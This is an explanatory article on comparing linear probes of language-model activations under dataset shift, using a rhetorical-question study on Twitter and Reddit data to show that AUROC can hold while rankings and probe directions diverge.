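# Why linear probes can keep a high AUROC under dataset shift while their rankings and directions diverge

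## Linear probes, dataset shift and the ways of comparing two probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive. Training the probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contributes. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov described probing as a prominent way of analysing language models, with known methodological limits.

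Probes are now also used as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that flag requests for help with cyber-attacks. These probes add almost no computation, because they read internal numbers that the language model computes anyway. The paper also reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. What happens to a probe when the data change therefore matters to engineers as well as scientists.

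### Activations, scores and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers. To represent a whole text as one vector, researchers usually take the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens.

Write h for the activation and w for the probe's weight vector, which has one weight for each number in h. The probe's score is the inner product

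w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

To get a yes or no, the researcher adds a constant b, the bias, and counts the text as positive when w·h + b is above zero. The bias doesn't affect the ranking of texts from most to least positive, since it shifts every score by the same amount. The length of w doesn't affect the ranking either, since doubling all the weights just doubles all the scores. The ranking therefore depends only on the direction of w, which is called the probe direction.

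Discarding the length also makes practical sense when a probe classifies all its training data correctly. Unless training penalises large weights, a longer weight vector then always fits a little better, so no best length exists. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts in an image network, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each, and kept only the probes' directions. The activations had far more dimensions than there were images, and every probe classified all its training images correctly.

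### How researchers find a direction

The simplest method requires no fitting. It uses the mean-difference direction, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used it on simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and found that it generalized to new datasets about as well as directions from more elaborate methods.

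Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A linear support vector machine uses the hinge loss instead. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss on an example is max(0, 1 − y(w·h + b)), so an example far enough on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss and does not affect the result. The two methods often give similar boundaries. When a straight boundary separates the training classes perfectly and nothing penalises large weights, plain gradient descent on logistic regression moves toward the boundary with the widest margin, which is also the one a support vector machine is designed to find.

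A further direction matters more as a yardstick than as a recipe. The mean difference takes no account of how widely the examples of one class scatter. Suppose the class means differ by 2 on each of two coordinates, but the variance within each class is 1 on the first coordinate and 9 on the second. Both coordinates carry the same average difference, and the second buries it in noise. The Fisher direction, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, corrects for this:

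w_F = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much the coordinates vary, singly and together, among examples of the same class. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the weight on noisy dimensions. If the two coordinates vary independently within each class, the mean difference is (2, 2) and the Fisher direction is (2, 2/9).

The gain shows up in the separation, the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

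separation(w) = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw).

In the example, the mean difference reaches 1.26 and the Fisher direction reaches 2.11, the highest value any linear probe can reach on these data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) restates the classical result that the Fisher direction always attains the maximum. Logistic regression also approaches this direction if both classes have Gaussian activations with the same covariance and there are many examples.

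Examples of real activations are rarely plentiful, and a covariance matrix for several thousand dimensions has no inverse when it is estimated from only a thousand or so texts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore add a constant λ to every diagonal entry before inverting. A small λ keeps most of the correction for noise, but as λ grows, the direction approaches the plain mean difference.

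Marks and Tegmark recommend the covariance correction only for test examples from the same distribution as the training examples, and use the mean difference alone for other test examples. The Fisher direction discounts the noise in one dataset, and another dataset may be noisy in different directions.

### Dataset shift and the transfer test

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of features and labels between two processes that generate data. An example is the shift between two collections of questions in which each question is labeled as either rhetorical (asked to make a point) or informational (asked to get an answer).

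Zhuang and Riloff, in *Exploring the Role of Context to Distinguish Rhetorical and Information-Seeking Questions*, collected 4,997 tweets from 2014, each containing one question and replying to the first tweet in a thread. Paid crowd workers labelled 47% of them rhetorical. In one example, someone tells a friend that they are welcome anytime and know the address, and the friend replies, "At the bottom of a sinkhole?" Ikumariegbe, Blanco and Riloff (2025), in *Studying Rhetorically Ambiguous Questions*, collected Reddit questions that end in "Why", "What", "Why not", "So" or "How", because these can be rhetorical or information-seeking depending on context. Two graduate students labelled the questions, and 63% of the final 971 are rhetorical. In a typical rhetorical example, a writer describes a career plan, asks "Why?" and answers in the next sentence.

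The Twitter and Reddit datasets differ in several ways at once. The Reddit passages are longer and more argumentative, their questions take a narrow set of forms, and a larger share of those questions are rhetorical. Different people also labeled the two datasets, following different instructions. *Shift Happens* names the pure cases separately: covariate shift when only the inputs change, prior probability shift when only the class shares change, and concept shift for some cases where the relation between input and label changes as well. Twitter and Reddit probably differ in all of these respects, as real pairs of datasets tend to.

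*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer between a Twitter dataset and a Reddit dataset. When Twitter is the source and Reddit is the target, for example, the transferred probe uses a direction found from Twitter's training examples, and the in-domain probe uses one found from Reddit's own 384 training questions. Both probes score the same activations, taken from the same layer of the same language model as it processes Reddit's 484 test questions, so any disagreement between them comes from their weights.

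Many transfer studies measure only how well the transferred probe separates the classes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), for instance, trains probes on textbook-style medical questions to predict whether a candidate answer is correct, and measures how far performance drops when the style, medical specialty or question bank changes. A small drop means the old direction still separates the classes, but other measures are needed to tell whether the old probe and a new one would rank the same questions highest.

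### Measuring separation and agreement

The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, slide a threshold down through the scores and plot, at each setting, the share of positives above it against the share of negatives above it. The area under the curve has a plainer meaning, which *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* traces to a 1982 publication by Hanley and McNeil: it is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. With a finite test set one simply counts:

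AUROC = (positive–negative pairs in the right order) / (all positive–negative pairs),

with ties counting half. A perfect probe gets 1 and coin-flipping gets 0.5. Each pair holds one example from each class, so a rise in the share of rhetorical questions from 47% to 63% would not, taken alone, alter the expected value.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three language models. AUROC on held-out texts was 0.96 to 0.98 with λ near the average within-class variance, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. Correcting for noise can therefore turn a poor detector into a very good one, even when the training and test texts come from the same dataset.

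Rank agreement compares two probes directly, without using the labels. Each probe orders the test examples by score, and the Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the difference between an example's two ranks.

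Two probes can both have an AUROC of 1 and still rank the same examples differently. Suppose a dataset has three positives, P1, P2 and P3, and three negatives, N1, N2 and N3. From highest score to lowest, probe A orders them P1 P2 P3 N1 N2 N3, and probe B orders them P3 P2 P1 N3 N2 N1.

| Example | Rank under A | Rank under B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| P3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
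| N1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| N2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| N3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Both probes rank the positive above the negative in all nine positive–negative pairs, so both have an AUROC of 1. But they order the members of each class in opposite ways, so the squared rank differences add up to 16 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54.

A correlation over the whole list can hide differences at the top and bottom, which are often the parts people use. A monitor may send only the highest-scoring examples to a human reviewer, and a researcher studying what a probe responds to will usually read the top-ranked texts. Yao and colleagues therefore take the fifth of the examples that each probe ranks highest and compute the Jaccard index of the two sets, which is the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. They do the same for the lowest fifth. The index is lower than the fraction of each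 set that is shared unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common. If each set holds 100 examples and they share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. Two unrelated rankings of a large dataset would give about 0.11. In the six-example case a fifth is not a whole number, but the top two are P1 and P2 under A and P3 and P2 under B, which gives an index of 1/3, or 0.33.

Plain cosine is computed from the probes' weight vectors alone, without the examples, as u·v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the two-coordinate example above, the mean difference and the Fisher direction have a cosine of 0.78, although both come from the same data. Moderate values are hard to judge because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is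 therefore much larger than expected by chance, but the angle between the directions is still more than 70 degrees. In their image network, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a cosine of 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which are different objects that tend to appear in the same rooms.

Plain cosine also weights every dimension equally, even though a dimension in which the activations barely vary has almost no effect on how a probe ranks them. For this reason, Ying and colleagues prefer the Mahalanobis cosine, which is weighted by the covariance of the data.

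These comparisons matter because researchers draw conclusions from transfer. Marks and Tegmark offered successful transfer between datasets as one of their lines of evidence that large language models represent truth along a line in activation space. The inference is natural, since if a direction found in one dataset works in another, the model presumably uses the same direction in both. But a transferred probe may separate the classes well and still rank the examples in a different order from the in-domain probe and have a different direction. It is then an open question what the transfer shows about how the model represents the concept.

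## An experiment on rhetorical questions: separation transfers, rankings do not

Yao and colleagues compared probes on the Twitter and Reddit questions described above, using AUROC, rank agreement, tail overlap and plain cosine. The probes kept an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 when transferred from one dataset to the other. Yet the fifth of the questions that a transferred probe ranked most rhetorical often shared less than a third of its members with the in-domain probe's top fifth.

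### The two datasets and the two models

The Twitter data (RQ in the paper) supplied 3,200 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Each example joins a question tweet to the tweet it answers, and the average length is 38.9 tokens. The Reddit data (SRAQ) supplied only 384 training examples. Each is the paragraph around a question, and the average length is 58.5 tokens.

The labels in both datasets are fairly reliable. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators beyond chance and equals 1 when they always agree, was 0.67 to 0.68 for pairs of Twitter annotators and 0.66 for the two students who labelled the Reddit questions. But each Twitter label is the majority vote of three people, while only one student labelled each Reddit training question, though both labelled every test question. The Reddit probes were therefore trained on fewer and probably noisier labels.

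The datasets also differ in how well a question's wording shows whether it is rhetorical. Zhuang and Riloff counted a question as rhetorical if its main purpose was something other than getting the information it literally asks for, so the class includes jokes, suggestions, sarcasm and complaints. The wording alone is often enough to identify these. A linear classifier that used only the words of the question tweet and a few simple features, such as the opening two words, the number of negations and any emoji after the question, reached an F1 score (a balance of missed cases and false alarms) of 73.5 out of 100. Adding information from the earlier tweet raised the score only to 75.5. The wording of the Reddit questions is much less informative. Ikumariegbe and colleagues give one example in which "Why not?" is used to accept an invitation to coffee and another in which it is used to ask for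 a reason. A probe trained on their data therefore has to get more of its signal from the surrounding text.

Yao and colleagues worked mainly with two open-weight language models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and trained probes at layers throughout each. They first compared last-token activations with averages over all tokens. With the mean-difference direction, both gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers. In deeper layers the last token did better, at about 0.8, and on Reddit the results from averages varied erratically from layer to layer. All the comparisons between probes therefore use the last token.

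On Reddit, probing the last token may introduce a cue that has little to do with rhetoric. Ikumariegbe and colleagues found that, among the test questions ending in "Why", 57% of the informational ones come at the end of the comment, compared with 9% of the rhetorical ones. For informational questions, the last token is therefore often the question mark, while rhetorical questions usually have more text after them. A probe could partly predict the label from this difference alone.

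### Reducing each dataset to 64 components

The activations have far more coordinates than the Reddit training set has questions. Yao and colleagues first compressed the activations with principal component analysis to reduce noise and keep training stable. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. They kept the first 64 directions, called principal components, and described each activation by its coordinates along them.

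They fitted the components separately for each dataset, so the fifth coordinate of a Twitter activation and the fifth coordinate of a Reddit activation refer to different directions in the model. To compare two probes, they had to translate both back into the full space. Let P be the matrix whose 64 rows are the components, and m the average training activation. The compressed activation is z = P(h − m). A probe with weights v on z then has the score

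v·z + b = (Pᵀv)·h + b − (Pᵀv)·m.

The probe's weight vector in the full space is therefore w = Pᵀv, the sum of the 64 components, each multiplied by its weight in v. The translated probe gives exactly the same scores as the compressed one and gives no weight to anything outside the 64 components.

Yao and colleagues found that compressing the activations to 64 components changed the mean-difference direction's AUROC by no more than one percentage point. They also found that the 64th component accounts for well under 1% of the variance, and they argue that later components would add little useful signal to the trained probes either. Small variance is weak evidence for that, because *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a linear probe could read how recently a model had learned something in training from low-variance directions, even though the two groups of activations overlapped completely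 along the two largest components. The AUROC check also doesn't show how the compression affects cosines.

### Two recipes on the same data already disagree

On new questions from the dataset they were trained on, the logistic and hinge-loss probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. The mean-difference direction scored clearly lower on Twitter but only slightly lower on Reddit. The Reddit probes had 384 training questions, which may have been too few for them to improve much on the mean-difference direction.

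The logistic and hinge-loss probes were almost identical, with cosines close to 1 at every layer and nearly the same rankings. The mean-difference direction differed from both. On Reddit, its cosine with them was only about 0.5, even though its AUROC was close to theirs. The table shows these comparisons alongside those across datasets.

| Probes compared | Plain cosine | Spearman correlation | Overlap of top fifths | Overlap of bottom fifths |
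|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic and hinge-loss, same training data | near 1 | near 1 | high | high |
| Mean-difference and trained, same training data | mostly below 0.7 on Twitter, about 0.5 on Reddit | 0.6 to 0.8 on Twitter, about 0.6 on Reddit | about 0.25 | about 0.5 |
| Transferred and in-domain | about 0.2 to 0.4 | moderate; for trained probes often 0.5 or lower in deep layers | often below 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

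The middle row involves no dataset shift. Both probes were trained on the same questions and ranked the same test questions from the same activations. They differed only in the method used to find the direction, and that difference alone produced a good part of the disagreement that appears under transfer.

### What happens across datasets

When a probe fitted on Twitter was applied to Reddit, or the reverse, its AUROC fell modestly, to between 0.7 and 0.8 across models and layers. But for the trained probes, the Spearman correlation with the in-domain probe's ranking often dropped to 0.5 or lower in the deeper layers. The mean-difference directions showed a similar pattern, with some exceptions. Some of this drop follows from the lower AUROC, since a probe that separates the classes less well must order some questions differently.

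The top fifth of the Reddit test set is about 97 questions. Two unrelated rankings would share about 19 of these top questions, while an overlap index of 0.2 corresponds to about 32. The mean-difference and trained probes from the same Reddit data had an index near 0.25, which means they shared about 39. The transferred and in-domain probes therefore agreed on more top questions than expected by chance, though often not many more, and on only somewhat fewer than the mean-difference and trained probes did.

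The two probes agreed more at the bottom of the list, where the questions look most informational. The index there was 0.3 to 0.4, which means that they shared 45 to 55 of their 97 lowest-ranked questions. Yao and colleagues noticed the same imbalance within each dataset and conclude that questions are informational in much the same way everywhere but rhetorical in many different ways. On Reddit, the class proportions alone would produce some of the imbalance, because about two thirds of the test questions are rhetorical.

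The results were broadly similar for two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for whole Reddit comments instead of single paragraphs. Results for a third additional model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, varied much more across layers and runs. The cause was not investigated.

### A ceiling on the cosine

The cosines between Twitter and Reddit directions are about 0.2 to 0.4 (angles of roughly 66 to 78 degrees), well above chance but far below 1. For the trained probes, the cosine stayed fairly steady across layers. For the mean-difference directions, it varied more and was highest in the middle layers of Llama and the later layers of Qwen.

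The compression may be part of the reason the cosine is below 1. Each translated direction lies inside the 64-dimensional subspace of its own dataset, and the two subspaces differ. Suppose the model had only three coordinates and the best direction for spotting rhetorical questions were (1, 1, 1) in both datasets. If the Twitter components covered the first and second coordinates and the Reddit components covered the first and third, the two probes would be (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their cosine would be 0.5, even though the best direction was the same in both datasets.

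The highest cosine that any Reddit probe can have with a Twitter direction of length 1 is the length of that direction's projection onto the Reddit subspace. If the projection has length 0.6, an observed cosine of 0.4 is two-thirds of the maximum, instead of the two-fifths it would be if the maximum were 1.

Yao and colleagues measured how far apart the subspaces are in two ways. One was the geodesic distance, which combines all 64 angles between the subspaces. The other was the average cosine between matching components (first with first, second with second, and so on), which stayed close to zero. This average can make subspaces look more different than they are. If two datasets had the same two leading components in opposite order, both cosines would be zero, although the components span the same plane. Neither measure gives the highest cosine possible for a particular probe direction,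 so the reported probe cosines could be close to that maximum or well below it.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a study of probes that detect deceptive answers, avoids the problem. It fitted 100 components to the source dataset alone and trained both the source and target probes on them. Because both probe directions lie in the same subspace, their cosine can take any value up to 1. However, the target probe can't use any information that the source components leave out.

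Rankings don't have this ceiling in the same form, but the compression affects them too. A Twitter probe applied to Reddit uses only the part of each Reddit activation that falls within the Twitter components, so it can't use any other differences between the Reddit questions, including ones the Reddit probe may use.

### What the top-ranked passages look like

To find out why the rankings differed, Yao and colleagues took one mean-difference direction from each dataset, at layer 48 of Qwen3-32B, and ranked all the Reddit passages by each direction. They then read the top-ranked passages and left some with socially sensitive content out of the published table.

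The Reddit direction ranked extended arguments highest. Its top passage is a short essay on human self-importance, in which the questions "Who but us cares?", "what does it accomplish?" and "So?" each open a new step. In the second, a commenter tells fan fiction writers that they could invent their own characters but don't want to, asks "Why not?" and answers at length. The third compares crime rates in Exeter and Watford, asks why and explains. The Twitter direction ranked these three passages 15th, 108th and 240th.

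The passage that the Twitter direction ranked highest is a paragraph of practical legal advice about a first offence and the likely cost. It ends with a joke: "What? you only drink to make other people more interesting?" The Reddit direction ranked it 230th. The second passage on the Twitter list is labelled as not rhetorical. Its writer is puzzled by a dispute over visiting rights and asks several real questions about it, and Yao and colleagues think it ranked so high because of its interrogative form. The third passage, which the Reddit direction ranked 237th, is a two-sentence exclamation about the height of hills in Estonia that begins "Wait, what?"

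They describe the contrast as one between rhetorical questions that organise a whole argument and short interrogative phrases with a local effect. The training data make that plausible. Tweets in 2014 were limited to 140 characters, and Zhuang and Riloff discarded tweets with more than one question, so the Twitter probe was trained on many short retorts but no chains of questions that develop an argument.

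However, 230th place is still in the top quarter of the 971 passages, and more than 600 of the passages are rhetorical, so the differences in rank are smaller than they first seem. The two directions mostly differed in which high-scoring passages they ranked at the very top. A few striking passages also can't show how common the contrast is further down the list.

Yao and colleagues therefore added a numerical check, using length as a rough proxy for extended argument. The top 1% of passages averaged 188.8 tokens when ranked by the Reddit direction and 126.4 when ranked by the Twitter direction. For the top 3%, the averages were 150.9 and 116.4. These differences fit their reading, though the top 1% is only about ten passages. But the average Reddit passage has 58.5 tokens, so the passages ranked highest by the Twitter direction were also about twice as long as usual, which shows that it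 does not simply pick out short texts.

Length also correlates with the label on Reddit. For questions ending in "Why", Ikumariegbe and colleagues found that comments with rhetorical questions averaged 283 tokens and those with informational questions 126. A probe trained on Reddit could therefore learn to score long passages as more rhetorical without detecting how an argument proceeds. The length check is as consistent with this simpler explanation as with the paper's.

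### The steering test

A probe can detect a property in activations using a direction that the model itself doesn't use. To test for an effect on behaviour, Yao and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. They had Qwen3-32B write one short follow-up question to each of 400 contexts from the Twitter data, half of which had originally come before a rhetorical question and half before an informational one. They added a mean-difference direction at one of seven layers, varying the strength α, and then had GPT-5.1 grade each question from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical).

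The grades rose fairly steadily with the strength α, reaching about 7 in several layers at α = 4.5. They rose most in layers 38, 43 and 45, and much less in layers 31 and 56. Contexts that had originally come before a rhetorical question got slightly higher grades than the others, so the model's output still depended partly on the conversation.

This is some evidence that the direction is related to how the model writes questions, and not only to how a probe sorts them. The evidence would be stronger with a control for the size of the change to the activations, since a large push in any direction might produce odd questions that a grader mistakes for rhetorical ones. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, ran such a control for another rhetorical habit, explaining by analogy. Random vectors of the same length left the average grade of Gemma-2-9B's answers at about 3.22 out of 5, while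 the analogy direction raised it to 3.94. Yao and colleagues report no comparable control.

The steering test has a more basic limit as evidence on whether there is one direction or several. All the contexts came from Twitter, and the experiment does not compare the effects of the Twitter and Reddit directions. If the Twitter direction had produced short retorts and the Reddit direction had produced questions that open an argument, the case for two distinct directions would be much stronger. If both had produced the same kind of question, the low cosine between the directions would matter less.

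### The inference to several directions

Yao and colleagues conclude that language models encode rhetorical questions through "multiple linear directions emphasizing different cues, rather than a single shared direction". They take the AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 under transfer as a sign of a "partially shared linear component", but they object to inferring from it a single dimension of rhetoric that every good probe would find.

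This is well supported as a warning about probes. Someone who used the Twitter probe to collect the most rhetorical comments on Reddit would get a largely different collection from someone who used the Reddit probe, and the difference would not show in the AUROC. The claim about the model also assumes that when two probes differ, the model's encoding of the concept differs too. Yao and colleagues take the disagreement between recipes within a single dataset as support for this assumption and more evidence of several directions. But that disagreement is also a reason to doubt the assumption, because recipes that treat noise differently can arrive at different directions even when the classes have only one underlying difference.

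Yao and colleagues limit their finding to two noisy social media datasets and to signals that a linear probe can read. Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, dates from April 2025 and ranks 142nd of 248 for general capability in Epoch AI's *Qwen3-32B*, so stronger models may organise rhetorical questions differently. Yao and colleagues add that a direction that separates two classes does not necessarily give control over the model's behaviour, and they call their steering results preliminary. They leave it to future work to distinguish a real feature of the model's representation from a set of directions that merely perform about equally well.

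## What AUROC leaves undetermined about a ranking

In the rhetorical-question experiment, the transferred probes kept most of their AUROC but differed from the in-domain probes in which questions they ranked as most rhetorical. This can happen because AUROC depends on only part of a ranking. Two good probes may rank examples very differently even when nothing unusual is happening, and the calculations below show how much difference to expect. The figures are original unless a source is named.

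### Which pairs AUROC counts

AUROC depends only on how a probe orders positive–negative pairs (*How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth*, 2017). How the probe orders two positives or two negatives relative to each other doesn't affect it.

In a balanced dataset, the within-class pairs that AUROC leaves out are about half of the total. For example, 500 positives and 500 negatives form 499,500 pairs, of which 250,000 contain one example from each class and 249,500 lie within a class. The within-class share grows as the class sizes become less equal. In a large dataset where the share of positives is π, it is π² + (1 − π)², which gives 53% for the Reddit questions and 82% for a dataset with one positive in ten.

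Reordering the positives among themselves, or the negatives among themselves, therefore doesn't change the AUROC. Suppose the labels in a ranking, from top to bottom, are positive, positive, negative, positive, negative. Five of the six positive–negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83, whichever positives fill the three positive places.

When AUROC is below 1, the rankings can differ even more, because two probes can make the same number of mistakes on different positive-negative pairs. Suppose the positives are split into two equal groups, P1 and P2, and the negatives into N1 and N2. From highest score to lowest, probe A ranks the groups P2, N1, P1, N2, and probe B ranks them P1, N2, P2, N1. Each has an AUROC of 0.75, but A's mistakes all come from ranking N1 above P1, and B's from ranking N2 above P2. If both probes use the same order inside each group, their Spearman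 correlation is about −0.5. Two probes trained to detect the same concept are unlikely to differ this much, but their AUROCs alone wouldn't rule it out.

### Two perfect probes

When both probes have an AUROC of 1, they order every positive–negative pair the same way and can differ only in the order within each class. We can work out the effect on their Spearman correlation by rescaling each rank to a position between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). In a large dataset, the variance of these positions is 1/12. With balanced classes and perfect separation, the average position is 1/4 for negatives and 3/4 for positives. The difference between these averages accounts for a variance of 1/16, or three quarters of the total. Variation within the classes accounts for the remaining quarter.

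The two probes agree completely about the first part. About the second, they agree only as far as their within-class rankings do, so

Spearman correlation = 0.75 + 0.25r,

where r is the average rank correlation within the two classes. If both within-class orders are exactly reversed, r is −1 and the Spearman correlation is 0.5. If they are unrelated it is 0.75, and if they are identical it is 1. (The six-example case in the first section had reversed orders and a correlation of 0.54, slightly above 0.5 because the dataset was so small.)

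On balanced data, two near-perfect probes that share nothing except the ability to separate the classes would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.75, so a correlation of that size is not evidence that they agree on anything else.

The benchmark changes with the class proportions. For a share π of positives, with within-class rank correlations r₁ among the positives and r₀ among the negatives, the formula becomes

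Spearman correlation = 3π(1 − π) + π³r₁ + (1 − π)³r₀.

With the Reddit proportions, two perfect probes have a Spearman correlation of 0.70 if their within-class orders are unrelated and 0.40 if those orders are reversed. When only one example in ten is positive, the correlations fall to 0.27 and −0.46. The correlation can be negative because most of the examples are negatives, and AUROC doesn't depend on how they are ordered among themselves. A low Spearman correlation is therefore much weaker evidence of a real difference between probes on data with few positives than on balanced data.

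### How much the tails should overlap

The overlap between two probes' top fifths also needs a benchmark. Two unrelated rankings of a large dataset have an overlap of 0.11, as noted in the first section. Two probes that separate the classes will have a higher overlap, even if they rank the examples within each class independently, because both top fifths consist mainly of positives.

When two probes perfectly separate balanced classes, the top fifth of each ranking contains 40% of the positives and no negatives. If each probe ranks the positives at random, independently of the other, the two top fifths share 16% of the positives (40% of 40%) and together cover 64%, which gives a Jaccard index of 16/64, or 0.25. More generally, if each top fifth contains a share q of the positives, the expected index is q/(2 − q). The same formula applies to the bottom fifth and the negatives.

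Random choices from a smaller class coincide more often, so unequal class sizes make the two ends of the ranking differ. About 63% of the Reddit questions are rhetorical, so the top fifth of the ranking takes up 32% of the rhetorical questions and the bottom fifth takes up 54% of the informational ones. On Twitter, 47% of the questions are rhetorical, so the difference is smaller and runs the other way.

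| Assumption | Overlap of top fifths | Overlap of bottom fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated rankings | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Perfect separation, balanced classes, random order within each class | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same with Reddit's proportions | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| The same with Twitter's proportions | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The Reddit row is close to the overlaps Yao and colleagues observed under transfer (often below 0.2 at the top and 0.3 to 0.4 at the bottom), so class balance may explain part of the gap between the two ends there. It can't be the whole explanation, because on Twitter class balance would produce slightly more agreement at the top than at the bottom.

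The benchmarks in the last three rows also assume perfect separation, but none of the rhetorical-question probes came close to it. Setting more realistic benchmarks requires relating AUROC to the correlation between scores.

### From separation to correlation

Two probes' scores can be correlated across a whole dataset for two reasons. Both probes give positives higher scores than negatives, and they may also agree about which examples within a class score higher. A short formula combines these. Scale each score so that its standard deviation within a class is 1. If d₁ and d₂ are the two probes' separations and r is now the ordinary correlation between their scores within a class, the correlation over the whole dataset is

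total correlation = (r + κd₁d₂) / √((1 + κd₁²)(1 + κd₂²)), with κ = π(1 − π).

For balanced classes, κ is 1/4. The numerator adds the within-class covariance to the covariance due to the difference between the class means, and the denominator does the same for each probe's variance. Ying and colleagues split the total covariance of whole activations in the same way, into the within-class covariance and a term for the mean difference.

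To use the formula, one needs the separations, and AUROC supplies them if the scores in each class are Gaussian with equal spread. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the derivation. Take a random positive and a random negative. The difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean d and standard deviation √2, so the probability that it is above zero is

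AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Inverting this gives d = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), which is 0.95 for an AUROC of 0.75 and 1.81 for an AUROC of 0.90. Real scores are only roughly Gaussian. In the tests by Ying and colleagues, 73% of the skewness values lay within 0.5 of zero, and 79% of the kurtosis values lay within 1.

If two probes have the same AUROC on balanced data and their scores are uncorrelated within each class, the formula reduces to d²/(4 + d²). The total correlation is then 0.19 when both probes have an AUROC of 0.75, and 0.45 when both have 0.90. Spearman correlations are similar, at 0.19 and 0.48. Moderately good probes can therefore have rankings that are only weakly correlated, and the correlation rises with AUROC even if their scores remain uncorrelated within each class.

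The same model gives better benchmarks for overlap in the tails. With Reddit's proportions, if both probes have an AUROC of 0.75 and their scores are uncorrelated within classes, the expected overlap is 0.15 at the top and 0.17 at the bottom. With a within-class correlation of 0.4, the expected overlaps rise to about 0.27 and 0.29, and the total correlation is about 0.5, close to what Yao and colleagues found in deeper layers.

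The scarcity of informational questions matters much less here than under perfect separation, because both tails now contain a mixture of classes. The observed gap between top and bottom is clearly larger than 0.02, which gives some support to Yao and colleagues' view that rhetorical questions vary more. But the gap could also arise because both probes respond to a simple cue that many informational questions share, or because the scores of one class are more skewed than those of the other.

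### Combining two probes to see whether they differ

A low correlation between two probes' scores within each class could mean that the probes pick up different information about the label, or that they respond to different irrelevant features of the text. A direct test is to combine their scores and see whether the classes separate better.

Suppose two probes have the same separation d, and average their scaled scores. The distance between the class means stays at d, but variation that the probes don't share partly cancels out. The standard deviation within a class falls from 1 to √((1 + r)/2), so the separation rises to

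d·√(2/(1 + r)).

The table shows the results for balanced classes and Gaussian scores.

| Within-class correlation | Total correlation, both AUROCs 0.75 | AUROC of the average | Total correlation, both AUROCs 0.90 | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.965 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.90 |

If two probes each have an AUROC of 0.75 and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging their scores should raise the AUROC to about 0.83. If the AUROC stays near 0.75 after averaging, the errors are positively correlated.

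Medical researchers face the same question when they combine several diagnostic measurements. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* describes a simulation in which more strongly correlated markers gave smaller gains, with the potential gain diminishing at correlations of about 0.7 and above. Similarly, in the table, a within-class correlation of 0.7 leaves a gain of only about 0.02.

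A simple average is not the best choice when one probe is much better than the other. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* gives the general solution for normally distributed markers, due to Su and Liu. For two scores with the same spread and correlation in both classes, the best weights produce a separation D, where

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2rd₁d₂)/(1 − r²).

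Yao and colleagues don't report such a test, but we can estimate its result from the formula. Suppose a Reddit probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on Reddit, a transferred Twitter probe has 0.75, and their scores have a total correlation of 0.5. The within-class correlation is then about 0.35, and the best combination of the two would have an AUROC of about 0.86. That gain of about 0.01 over the Reddit probe alone would be hard to detect with 484 test questions. If the scores were uncorrelated within each class, the combination would reach 0.89.

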